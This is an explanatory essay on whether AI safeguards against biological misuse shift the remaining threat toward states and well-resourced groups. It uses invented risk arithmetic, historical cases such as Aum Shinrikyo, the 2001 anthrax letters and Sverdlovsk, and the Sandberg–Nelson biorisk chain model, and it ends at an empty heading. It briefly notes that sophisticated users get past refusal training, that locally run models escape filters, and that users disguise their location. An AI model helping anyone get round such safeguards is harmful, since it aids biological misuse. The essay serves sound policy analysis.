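# Whether AI safeguards shift the threat of biological attack toward states and well-resourced organisations

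## What the claim says, and how a share of risk differs from an amount of risk

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and help plan and troubleshoot experiments. That help is useful to medicine, but some of it would also be useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models therefore train them to refuse certain questions about dangerous organisms, filter users' questions and the models' answers, and close the accounts of people who seem to be preparing an attack. They designed most of these measures to stop people with bad intentions and little or no training in biology.

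If AI safeguards keep untrained attackers from getting anything useful, the remaining threat must come from governments with weapons programmes, organisations with money and staff, scientists who misuse the access their jobs give them, and laboratory accidents. On this view, safeguards shift the threat toward states and other well-resourced actors. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), a news summary of a policy analysis, describes a related idea, that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state programme mostly calls for deterrence. The claim that safeguards shift the threat combines arithmetic about shares of risk with a prediction about how attackers behave, and the two need different evidence.

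### Where the threat comes from

Money, skill, motive and numbers all add to a threat, but a given type of attacker may have some of these without the others. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposed describing any hypothetical attacker on six separate scales: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and premises, money, and time. The money scale runs from below $1,000 to above $10 million, and the organisation scale runs from one person, or a cluster of up to four, to institutions of a hundred or more. To show why the scales should stay separate, Zhang gives the example of a small cell of home-grown extremists, who may be poor and badly equipped but knowledgeable and patient.

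Novices sit near the bottom of most of these scales. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines them as people with less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic facilities at home. Companies use looser definitions in the policies that set their safety thresholds. In the texts Zhang collected, OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's comparable category includes people with undergraduate science or engineering degrees. Under a looser definition, more of the total risk counts as novice risk, so a safeguard against novices appears to cover more of it.

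A lone actor is one person, or a very small group, without an organisation behind them. Many would be novices, but some would be experts. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, roughly estimated how many people could synthesise a virus in a laboratory: 20% of about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 1% of 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.1% of 200 million others. That gives about 30,000 capable people with the doctorate and 400,000 without it, because the less trained are so numerous. Righetti also estimated that the less trained are less likely to attempt an attack. The chance that a person would do so in a given year was put at three in ten million for the doctorate holders and one in a hundred million for the least qualified.

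Organised groups are rarer than lone actors, but they can divide the work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that a group can pool skills and equipment to turn information into an operation, whereas a lone actor with the same information is still limited by their own expertise and practical ability.

States have the most resources for a biological attack, but perhaps not the strongest motive. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted US government concern about the possible capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. It still judged large-scale state attacks unlikely in the near term, because biological weapons are unwieldy and imprecise and can sicken the attacker's own population. If AI allowed more precise weapons, a possibility CNAS called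 speculative, states would have more reason to use them. Chan and colleagues expect AI to improve states' skills only slightly in relative terms, because those skills are already high. But they warn that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories.

Insiders are people who misuse their legitimate access to dangerous materials, knowledge or tools. Few people have such access, and presumably very few of them want to harm anyone, but any who do are already past the obstacles that stop everyone else.

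Accidents require no motive. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious, and deliberate misuse as rarer but often more severe. Sudarshan and Hersman expect AI to bring more people into advanced biological work, including a "gray zone" of under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers without safety training, whose intentions are harmless or unclear.

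The categories partly overlap. An insider can be a lone actor, a government can sponsor a group, and weapons programmes have accidents. Anyone who adds up the risks has to assign each event to one category so that it is counted only once.

### What the safeguards do, and to whom

Model-level safeguards, in the broad sense, are all the measures a company applies to a model or to the service through which people use it. They include filters, monitoring, rules about who may use what, and changes to the model's own parameters. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, uses the phrase only for parameter changes and calls filters and monitoring “system-level”.

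Before training, a company can remove texts on dangerous procedures so that the model never learns from them. The removal applies equally to a government laboratory and a teenager, but it hinders them to very different degrees. An experienced scientist can work from the published literature and does not need a chatbot to translate the jargon, as Batalis observed in *AI and Biorisk* of the chatbots of autumn 2023. Later, in refusal training, the developer shows the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them. This works best on people who ask plainly. Zhang notes that more technically sophisticated users are better able to get past safeguards. A large organisation can hire such people.

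A classifier is a separate program that checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks those in a forbidden category. It catches some of what refusal training misses, but it also sometimes blocks legitimate scientists. Monitoring tracks a user's behaviour over time and can lead to a ban even when no single question seemed alarming. Both apply to anyone who uses the company's own service, whether novice, group member or state employee, but not to an organisation that runs a model on its own computers.

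Access rules determine who can use a model. Of the Frontier Model Forum's technical safeguards, only blocking users in sanctioned countries is aimed expressly at states suspected of weapons work, and the Forum concedes that users can disguise their location and that sanctions lists match the real threats imperfectly. Identity checks make misuse riskier for the person who tries it, but an insider passes them with a real name and a real institution, which is one reason Chan and colleagues consider model-level safeguards less effective against insiders. All these measures do little to prevent accidents, because the lab worker has a legitimate purpose and may not be using a model at all.

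The percentage of dangerous requests a safeguard blocks therefore means different things for different attackers, since the same percentage can be a large cut in risk from novices and almost no cut in risk from states. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* outlines a system of "safeguard levels" that would rate a deployment against different threat actors. It adds that current evaluations do not cover all protections. The gaps include access controls, the category that includes the measure aimed at states.

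### Three meanings of “shift”

When people say that the threat shifts toward states, they may mean only that states make up a larger fraction of it. That fraction can grow without state programmes doing anything new, if the threat from other actors shrinks.

They may mean displacement, in which attackers stopped by the safeguards turn to another tool, method or target, or to a sponsor. This claim needs evidence about how attackers behave. The Frontier Model Forum raises the possibility when it says that refusals could lead malicious users to diversify their methods and so make misuse less visible. It therefore treats monitoring as a possible substitute for outright refusal, as well as a complement to it.

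Or they may mean that defenders, such as governments and companies, can move attention and money to other dangers once novices look contained. Sudarshan and Hersman call for such a move in their GovAI report, which starts from the premise that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should give accidents more weight. In 2023, Batalis had raised a different concern, that a focus on AI alone could draw effort away from biosecurity gaps that have nothing to do with AI.

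The three kinds of shift affect the amount of risk differently. A rise in states' share of the risk does not in itself increase the danger from states. Displacement restores some of the danger that the safeguard removed, and could in principle add more than was removed. A change in defenders' spending can lower the remaining risk if they spend well, but it can also raise the risk that the safeguard had reduced if they pay for the new effort by dismantling the safeguard.

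### An invented example

The following figures are invented and leave out insiders to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the annual chance of a serious biological event is 0.4% from novices, 0.1% from organised groups, 0.2% from states and 0.3% from accidents. A safeguard then removes three quarters of the novice risk and leaves the other risks unchanged.

| Source | Annual risk without safeguard | Share | Annual risk with safeguard | Share |
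|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.4% | 40% | 0.1% | 14% |
| Organised groups | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 14% |
| States | 0.2% | 20% | 0.2% | 29% |
| Accidents | 0.3% | 30% | 0.3% | 43% |
| Total | 1.0% | 100% | 0.7% | 100% |

(Strictly, independent probabilities do not simply add. The exact chance of at least one event is 0.9965% in the first case, so the error is negligible at this scale.)

The state share rises from 20% to about 29%, while the chance of a state attack stays at 0.2%. The state share rises only because the safeguard reduced the risk from novices. The share of every source the safeguard doesn't affect grows by the same factor, 1.0 divided by 0.7, or about 1.43. Accidents end up with the largest share, though headlines about the shift rarely mention them.

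The state share of the risk can rise even when the risk from states falls. If the safeguard also cuts the state risk by a tenth, to 0.18%, the total becomes 0.68% and the state share is about 26%, still above the original 20%. A source's share rises whenever its own risk falls by a smaller proportion than the total does.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose that, while the safeguard holds novices back, better models help state programmes and raise their risk from 0.2% to 0.3%. The total becomes 0.8% and the state share 37.5%. Part of the rise in the share is arithmetic and part reflects a real increase in danger, but nobody could separate the two from the share alone. The safeguard didn't cause the real increase, which the better models would have produced without it. The proper comparison is with the same year and the same models without the safeguard, rather than with the year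 before.

That comparison also implies a limit on how much risk a model-level safeguard can remove, because some of the risk existed before the models. Righetti estimates the risk from lone actors today and in a scenario where AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people produce workable attack plans. Without further mitigations, the estimated annual probability of an epidemic from a lone-actor attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. A perfect safeguard would remove about 0.85 percentage points and leave the original 0.15. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Righetti left states out of the estimate, judging that they need a separate analysis, so these numbers cannot be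 used to calculate states' share of the risk.

### Adding displacement

In the table, the attackers whom the safeguard stops simply disappear. Some of them would presumably try something else. Call the blocked risk B, the fraction of it that moves to another route d, and the harm of the new route relative to the old one k. The safeguard takes away B, and the displaced part comes back as B × d × k. The net benefit is

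B − Bdk = B(1 − dk),

which is positive as long as dk is below 1.

In the invented example, B is 0.3 percentage points. If half of the blocked risk moves elsewhere (d = 0.5) and the new route is 40% as harmful (k = 0.4), then dk is 0.2 and the net benefit is 0.24 points. The total falls to 0.76% instead of 0.7%. At the same d, the benefit would disappear if the new route were twice as harmful as the one the safeguard closed. If only a quarter of the risk moved, the new route would have to be four times as harmful. Since d cannot exceed 1, displacement can raise the total above its original level only if k is above 1.

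Attackers presumably start with the route that suits them best, so their second choice should usually serve them less well. But they may choose the first route for convenience, and a less convenient one can be harder to watch, which is the Frontier Model Forum's concern about visibility. The size of d depends largely on how good the alternatives are, especially the models that anyone can download and run without a company's filters.

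The state share also depends on where the displaced risk goes. If the 0.06 percentage points that return in this example all go to organised groups, the state share is about 26%. If they all go to state programmes, state risk rises from 0.2% to 0.26%, and its share rises to 34%. The safeguard has made states more dangerous only in this second case, which rests on a strong assumption that a government programme would find it worthwhile to recruit someone who needed a chatbot to explain the biology. It is easier to imagine a skilled group losing its access and finding a sponsor.

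Displacement can also happen within a single attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models an attack as a series of stages and multiplies the chances of completing each one, so AI help with planning raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The paper warns that modelling only one route through a stage such as acquisition understates the attacker's chances, because someone who fails by one route may succeed by another. Assessing a safeguard against one route at a time therefore overstates how well it works.

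### When the events are not equally bad

So far every event has counted the same, which is wrong because events differ in severity. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expresses the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as the rate of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the severity of a success. When there are several sources of risk, the total expected harm is the sum of each source's probability of causing an event multiplied by the severity of that event.

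Suppose the death tolls in the invented example are 1,000 for an event caused by novices or by accident, 10,000 for one caused by an organised group and 100,000 for one caused by a state. Without the safeguard, expected deaths per year are then 4 from novices, 10 from groups, 200 from states and 3 from accidents, or 217 in all. The safeguard prevents 3 of these expected deaths. It reduces the probability of an event by 30% but the expected harm by only about 1.4%. States accounted for more than nine tenths of the expected harm before the safeguard existed.

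These tolls rest on the assumption that weak actors can cause only small disasters. That assumption may fail for a contagious disease, because once an outbreak is spreading, the death toll depends mainly on the pathogen and the response to it, and much less on the attacker's budget. Righetti uses 2.5 million deaths as the central figure for an attack that becomes an epidemic, whatever the attacker's qualifications. If novices could start the same epidemics as states, their attacks would be equally severe, and the shares in the table would apply to harm as well as probability. Much of the disagreement over how far safeguards against novices reduce the total danger is about whether AI help would let people with few resources obtain a contagious agent.

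### What a safeguard is worth, and what the next one is worth

A safeguard's value is the absolute harm it prevents, after accounting for displacement and subtracting its costs. That value does not depend on the share of the remaining risk that comes from other sources. In the table, the safeguard lowers the annual risk by 0.3 percentage points, and it would do the same if the state risk were ten times larger. If a government concluded from the 29% figure that states are now the problem, and let the safeguard lapse to pay for something else, the annual risk would go back up by 0.3 points.

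The risk that remains after the safeguard does affect which measure should come next. Suppose one further measure would halve the novice risk and another would halve the state risk. Before the safeguard, halving the novice risk removes 0.2 points and halving the state risk removes 0.1. Afterwards, only 0.1 points of novice risk are left, so halving it removes 0.05, while halving the state risk still removes 0.1. The state measure now takes priority, although nothing about states has changed. With the unequal death tolls, it would have taken priority even before the safeguard.

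The case for spending on a remaining risk depends on its size, but also on whether anyone knows how to reduce it, and at what price. Accidents hold the largest share of probability in the example, and a programme that cut them by a third would lower the total probability as much as halving the state risk would. The programme might well be cheaper, since much of it would consist of training, containment and reporting near misses, all of which GovAI recommends. But on the invented death tolls, it would save one expected life a year, while halving the state risk would save a hundred.

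## The record before AI: Aum Shinrikyo, the 2001 anthrax letters and the Soviet programme

In three of the best-known cases involving biological weapons, every known death traces back to a government facility, provided the FBI correctly identified the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult, sprayed what it hoped were deadly bacteria and toxins around Tokyo but, as far as anyone can tell, killed nobody with them. The anthrax letters killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them. At least 66 people died in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 after anthrax spores escaped from a military plant.

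### How rare attacks are, and how little that proves

The Global Terrorism Database lists 209,706 attacks by non-state groups and individuals since 1970. Only 36 of them, or about one in 5,800, involved a biological weapon, according to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (2025).

The count is larger if it includes plots and attempts to obtain materials. *WMD Terrorism* (Ackerman and Jacome, 2018) used a University of Maryland database that includes both. Of its 517 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear cases since 1990, 107 involved biological agents. The most common biological weapons were simple toxins such as ricin, which can poison people but cannot spread from person to person. Public databases presumably also miss some plots that intelligence services know about. CNAS quotes Jeff Alstott,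 a former US National Security Council official, who told Congress in 2023 that the classified record contained “fairly recent close-ish calls” with non-state actors seeking to use biological weapons on a strategic scale.

No known terrorist attack since 1970 has started an epidemic, but half a century is too short to show that the risk is low. If the chance of such an attack is the same every year, p, then the chance of fifty years without one is (1 − p)^50. That is 93% if p is 0.15%, Righetti's estimate for lone actors today, and about 61% if p is 1%, the estimate for a future in which AI helps many more people. It falls to 5% only when p reaches roughly 6%.

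The record counts against very high estimates, but it can hardly distinguish an annual chance of 0.15% from one of 1%. At Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, 0.15% means 3,750 expected deaths a year and 1% means 25,000. Deaths from the anthrax letters, averaged over the same fifty years, come to one a decade. The underlying chance may also have changed over time. CNAS points out that gene editing, DNA synthesis and laboratories that run experiments for remote customers are changing the risks independently of AI.

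### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he set out to hasten it after a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections. Bleek's account of the weapons programme, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, draws largely on interviews that former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and colleagues held with leading members, some of them on death row.

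The cult first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. The Danzig team estimates that it produced 450 tonnes of yellow liquid. In 1990 members sprayed large volumes of it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill. The liquid had not affected mice either, and a member who reportedly slipped into a fermenting tank nearly drowned but was not poisoned.

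The cult next tried anthrax. On 1 July 1993, neighbours of its eight-storey building in Kameido, in eastern Tokyo, saw mist coming from the roof and lodged 118 complaints about the smell. Environmental officials photographed the spraying and collected some of the fluid, which they refrigerated but did not test for microbes. Six years later, the one remaining sample went to a laboratory in Arizona. Takahashi, Keim and colleagues report in *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (2004) that all 48 bacterial colonies selected for genetic analysis matched a strain used in Japan to vaccinate animals. The strain is generally harmless to people with healthy immune systems. A telephone survey of doctors at 39 medical facilities near the building found no cases that looked like anthrax.

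Besides using a harmless strain, the cult had a weak suspension and a sprayer that leaked and kept breaking down. Bleek calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that if the cult had avoided one mistake, another would probably have stopped it. With a dangerous strain, its members would have struggled to grow the bacteria and, if they had succeeded, would almost certainly have exposed themselves.

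Fear of the police set the cult back too. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know about. It also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators could have traced the order.

After these failures Aum relied on chemical weapons, which it had been developing in parallel. In March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. This is displacement in the sense of the previous section, although the obstacle was the cult's own incompetence and not a safeguard. The sarin attack was deadlier than Aum's biological attacks had been, but the value of blocking the biological route depends on how it compares with the biological attacks Aum could have carried out with competent help.

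### Why money and scientists were not enough

Accounts differ on how much biology the cult knew. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, said in a Hear This Idea interview (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that Aum's staff had practically no relevant expertise. Bleek records that the head of the programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine before doing doctoral work in virology, and that another senior member was a medical doctor. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because the cult chose to work with bacteria and, in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, skill with one organism transfers poorly to another.

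Her wider argument is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people cannot fully put into words and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. She gives the example of a young Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one step of a virus experiment. He mastered it there but could not repeat it after he went home, and his colleagues suspected a difference in the water.

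Some of this knowledge is held by a team and is lost when the team breaks up. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how Soviet scientists in Russia sent their anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan for production. The plant received samples and detailed written instructions, but the work still took five years. Its staff made real progress only after the original designers came to work alongside them, and adapting the process to local conditions then took three more years of testing. The resulting weapon differed from the original.

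Secrecy makes all of this harder. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that organisation and management can decide whether a programme succeeds, and that covert programmes suffer most because hiding the work restricts the flow of knowledge. A scientist stuck on a problem may not know that a colleague has already solved it. Leaders also promote people they trust over people who know the subject. Ouagrham-Gormley told the podcast Hear This Idea that the South African programme once put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities because he was loyal to the programme's head.

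She argues in her article that people without the relevant training cannot tell good AI advice from bad, and that even correct instructions leave them without the hands-on skill to follow them. If she is right, a chatbot's written advice would not have helped Aum succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety assessments create false confidence when they treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier, and they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

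The bomb shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult chemistry, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reported that Danzig drew this distinction when he presented his findings on Aum. He said that a suitably trained person can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Aum's record supports this, since the same secretive organisation succeeded with sarin but failed with anthrax. Brent and McKelvey also cite past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses, which bear more directly on the dispute.

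Aum's experience is also a limited guide to attacks with contagious diseases. Neither anthrax nor botulinum toxin normally spreads from person to person, so the cult had to deliver a harmful dose to every victim itself, which caused much of its trouble. Delivery would matter less with a contagious disease, although obtaining, growing and handling the organism would still be difficult. Ackerman and Jacome found no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent by any non-state group. That is reassuring, but it also means the record provides little evidence about the kind of attack behind the highest estimates of harm.

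### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died. The letters included the words “Death to America” and “Allah is great”. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in September 2026, recalls that the letters shaped President Bush's view of the terrorist threat because they seemed to show that terrorists were already using weapons of mass destruction in the United States.

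The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and that he had acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* treats the letters as the only successful terrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period.

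In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the FBI's laboratory work. It agreed that the spores in the letters resembled those in a flask that Ivins kept, which was consistent with the FBI's account. But it found that investigators had not fully ruled out other explanations and could not establish the spores' origin from the scientific evidence alone. The committee also saw no scientific basis for estimating the time or skill needed to prepare the spores. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI's case also rested on other evidence, such as his unusual night hours in the laboratory.

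These doubts affect who sent the letters more than what kind of threat they represented. The spores belonged to a strain that laboratories used for research, so even if Ivins was innocent, the sender probably had access to such a laboratory or got the spores from an insider. The doubt about skill matters more, because people often cite the letters as proof that only a top expert could have made the powder, and the committee's finding does not support that claim.

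The method of delivery limited the death toll. Ackerman and Jacome describe the spores as sophisticated and the envelope as crude. It is unclear whether the sender wanted more deaths, since some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin.

### Biopreparat and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, in 1972. Within about two years the Soviet government had created Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said it employed more than 30,000 people. Managers told many junior employees that the research was civilian or defensive, and only those with the right clearance learned its real purpose.

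Even on this scale, the work was slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that Vector, a Soviet virus laboratory set up in the 1970s, recruited leading civilian virologists, but experienced weapons scientists still spent about five years teaching them weapons work. Veterans of the American programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, told her it took them about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited.

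The people the Soviet programme killed were Soviet citizens. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The facility belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not to Biopreparat, though popular accounts often merge the two. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, Matthew Meselson and colleagues counted at least 66 deaths and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind.

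That is about thirteen times the toll of the anthrax letters, from an unintended event. It could go under states or accidents in the previous section's tables, and the choice changes the shares a good deal. The same difficulty arises on a far larger scale with COVID-19, for which CNAS gives an estimate of nearly 29 million deaths. Bergen says it is unsettled whether the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan or passed from animals at a market. If it leaked, accidents caused nearly all the deaths in the modern record of human-caused biological harm, and deliberate attacks since 1970 caused a negligible share.

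### Why states have mostly held back

During the Second World War, the Japanese army spread plague and other diseases in China. Since then, no government is known to have launched a large biological attack, even though several have had weapons programmes. Nabi (2026) notes in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the Soviet Union never used Biopreparat's weapons in an operation.

Drawing on the work of the scholar Michelle Bentley, Nabi attributes this restraint to a taboo supported by disgust at the use of disease as a weapon, the risk that it will also harm the side that uses it, and the ban in the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet case suggests that these supports differ in strength. The treaty did not stop the Soviet Union from building the weapons, so something else, alone or together with the treaty, probably prevented their use.

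Fear of losing control may deter states from using biological weapons, though it applies less to anthrax, which a state can aim at a target without starting a chain of infections. Fear of retaliation may also deter them. Ackerman and Jacome observe that terrorists usually have no known location to strike, whereas a state has territory, leaders and forces that an enemy can attack. But a victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked, so a government that thought it could hide its role would have less to fear. The FBI needed nearly seven years to identify its suspect in the anthrax case, and thirteen years passed before Moscow admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

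Some apparent restraint may also be failure. Iraq and South Africa both ran programmes that, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, never succeeded in developing a weapon. If a country could not make a reliable weapon, that is enough to explain why it did not use one, with or without a taboo. To the extent that inability explains why states have made so few biological attacks, better tools could lead to more, including tools that help trained scientists more than beginners.

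States have not shown the same restraint with small attacks. In 1978 an assassin in London killed the Bulgarian defector Georgi Markov with ricin delivered from the tip of an umbrella. Bergen considers this almost certainly the work of the KGB or an allied service. Poisoning one person carries little risk of backfiring and is relatively easy to deny, so the case fits the view that governments weigh the consequences rather than simply rejecting the method.

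### Which states the United States accuses today

In its April 2025 report on compliance with arms control agreements, the US State Department (2025) discussed China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention. The department assesses that North Korea has a “dedicated, national-level offensive” programme, as Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reported, and that its capabilities go back to at least the 1960s. The 2021 edition of the report had already alleged that Russia had an offensive programme in violation of the treaty.

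The Washington Times (2025) summarised the findings on the others. According to the report, China's military continued research with possible weapons uses in 2024 and was using AI in that research, and Iran's research raised concerns about its compliance. An allegation of suspicious research is weaker than an allegation of an active weapons programme, though headlines tend to conflate the two.

Outsiders cannot check most of the intelligence behind these assessments, and American officials have made mistakes in this field before. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that, as Bergen recounts, did not exist. Assuming that a country has no programme can also be a mistake, since Biopreparat operated for years behind its civilian cover. Even if all the allegations are correct, they concern what governments can do or are trying to do, and are little evidence of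 whether any government would start an epidemic on purpose.

### Means and motive

A common view is that states have the means for a biological attack but no motive, while terrorists have the motive but lack the means. Aum fits this view well, because it wanted to kill large numbers of people but could not make a working biological weapon, despite having money and some trained people.

Most terrorists have shown little interest in biology. The Islamic State at its height controlled more people than live in New York City and drew 40,000 foreign recruits, but its most ambitious unconventional weapon was a chemical one, low-concentration mustard gas. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed. Guns and vehicles are easier for someone who simply wants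 to kill. Others have not aimed to kill. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella to make people briefly ill. They infected 751 people, 45 of whom went to hospital, and nobody died.

The summary also oversimplifies states. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on its weapons, so it presumably saw some circumstances in which it would use them, probably a great war, which never came. Iraq had enough motive to start a programme but lacked the expertise to make it work, which is closer to the usual picture of a terrorist group than of a superpower.

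If Ivins sent the letters, he did so for his own reasons, using a laboratory, dangerous bacteria and years of practice that the government had given him. Prosecutors suggested that he hoped to revive support for the anthrax vaccine he had worked on. Few people have such access, and people like him are rare, but one was enough to cause the deadliest known bioterrorist attack in American history. Dividing the threat into capable governments and incapable terrorists leaves out insiders like him.

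AI safeguards aimed at people without expertise would have mattered most for Aum, since a capable model might have helped the cult work out why its test mice stayed healthy. They would have made little difference to the anthrax letters or the Sverdlovsk release.

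## A 2020 model of whether weak or powerful actors are likelier to cause a biological event

Past attacks are too few to settle whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones are the greater danger. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020, *Health Security*) approaches the question with a simple mathematical model. The answer depends mostly on how many steps lie between wanting to cause a biological event and causing one. If there are many steps, the culprit is probably a powerful actor, with ample skill, money and staff, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but if there are few, weak actors can quickly become the likelier source. AI may make some of the steps easier, and safeguards may make them hard again, so the model can help work out how safeguards affect each kind of actor.

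### The chain and its formulas

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson call the steps leading to a biological event a biorisk chain. As *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) summarises it, a person with a harmful intention forms a biological idea, turns it into data such as a genome, turns the data into a living organism, grows and tests the organism, and releases it. Failure at any step ends the attempt. The intention can be malicious, irresponsible or misguided, so the chain also covers some people who never meant to hurt anyone.

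The model assumes that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. The model also assumes that the number of actors falls with power along a power law, so that doubling the power always divides the number by the same amount. Many formulas have these shapes. The following pair makes it possible to derive the results by hand:

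s(P) = P / (P + P₀)

n(P) = C / P^a

Here P is an actor's power, s(P) is the chance of passing one step, and P₀ is the power at which that chance is one half. An actor with power P₀/9 passes a step 10% of the time, and one with power 9P₀ passes it 90% of the time. The curve looks S-shaped on a logarithmic scale of power. The function n(P) gives the number of actors in a band around P, such as the band from P to 2P. C sets the overall number, and a determines how fast it falls as power increases. If a is 1, each doubling of power halves the number of actors.

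If the N steps are independent and equally hard, an actor passes all of them with probability s(P)^N. The expected number of successes from the band is then

E(P) = n(P) × s(P)^N.

### Many steps or few

To find the likeliest culprit, compare actors at one level of power with actors 1% more powerful. The stronger actors are about a% fewer. Each of them is about (1 − s)% likelier to pass any one step, and so about N(1 − s)% likelier to pass all N. Expected successes rise with power as long as this gain is larger than the loss in numbers, and they peak where the two are equal:

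N(1 − s) = a, which gives s = 1 − a/N and P = P₀(N − a)/a.

When a is 1 and there are seven steps, the most likely culprit has power 6P₀ and passes each step about 86% of the time. With two steps, it has power P₀ and passes each step half the time. With one step, the gain from more power never outweighs the loss, so the weakest actors are the most likely source.

The same thing happens with three hypothetical classes of actor. Suppose there are 10,000 lone actors, 100 organised groups and 5 states, and each actor tries once. A lone actor passes each step with probability 0.1, a group with probability 0.5 and a state with probability 0.9. The expected numbers of successes are as follows.

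| Steps | Lone actors | Groups | States | State share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 75% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 48% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.25 | 3.3 | 31% |
| 3 | 10 | 12.5 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 4.05 | 3% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.5 | 0.4% |

States have the most expected successes when there are six or seven steps, groups when there are three to five, and lone actors when there are one or two. Shortening the chain from seven steps to one nearly doubles the expected successes of states but multiplies those of lone actors by a million, so states' share of the total falls sharply even as the danger from them grows.

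### What AI and safeguards do to the chain

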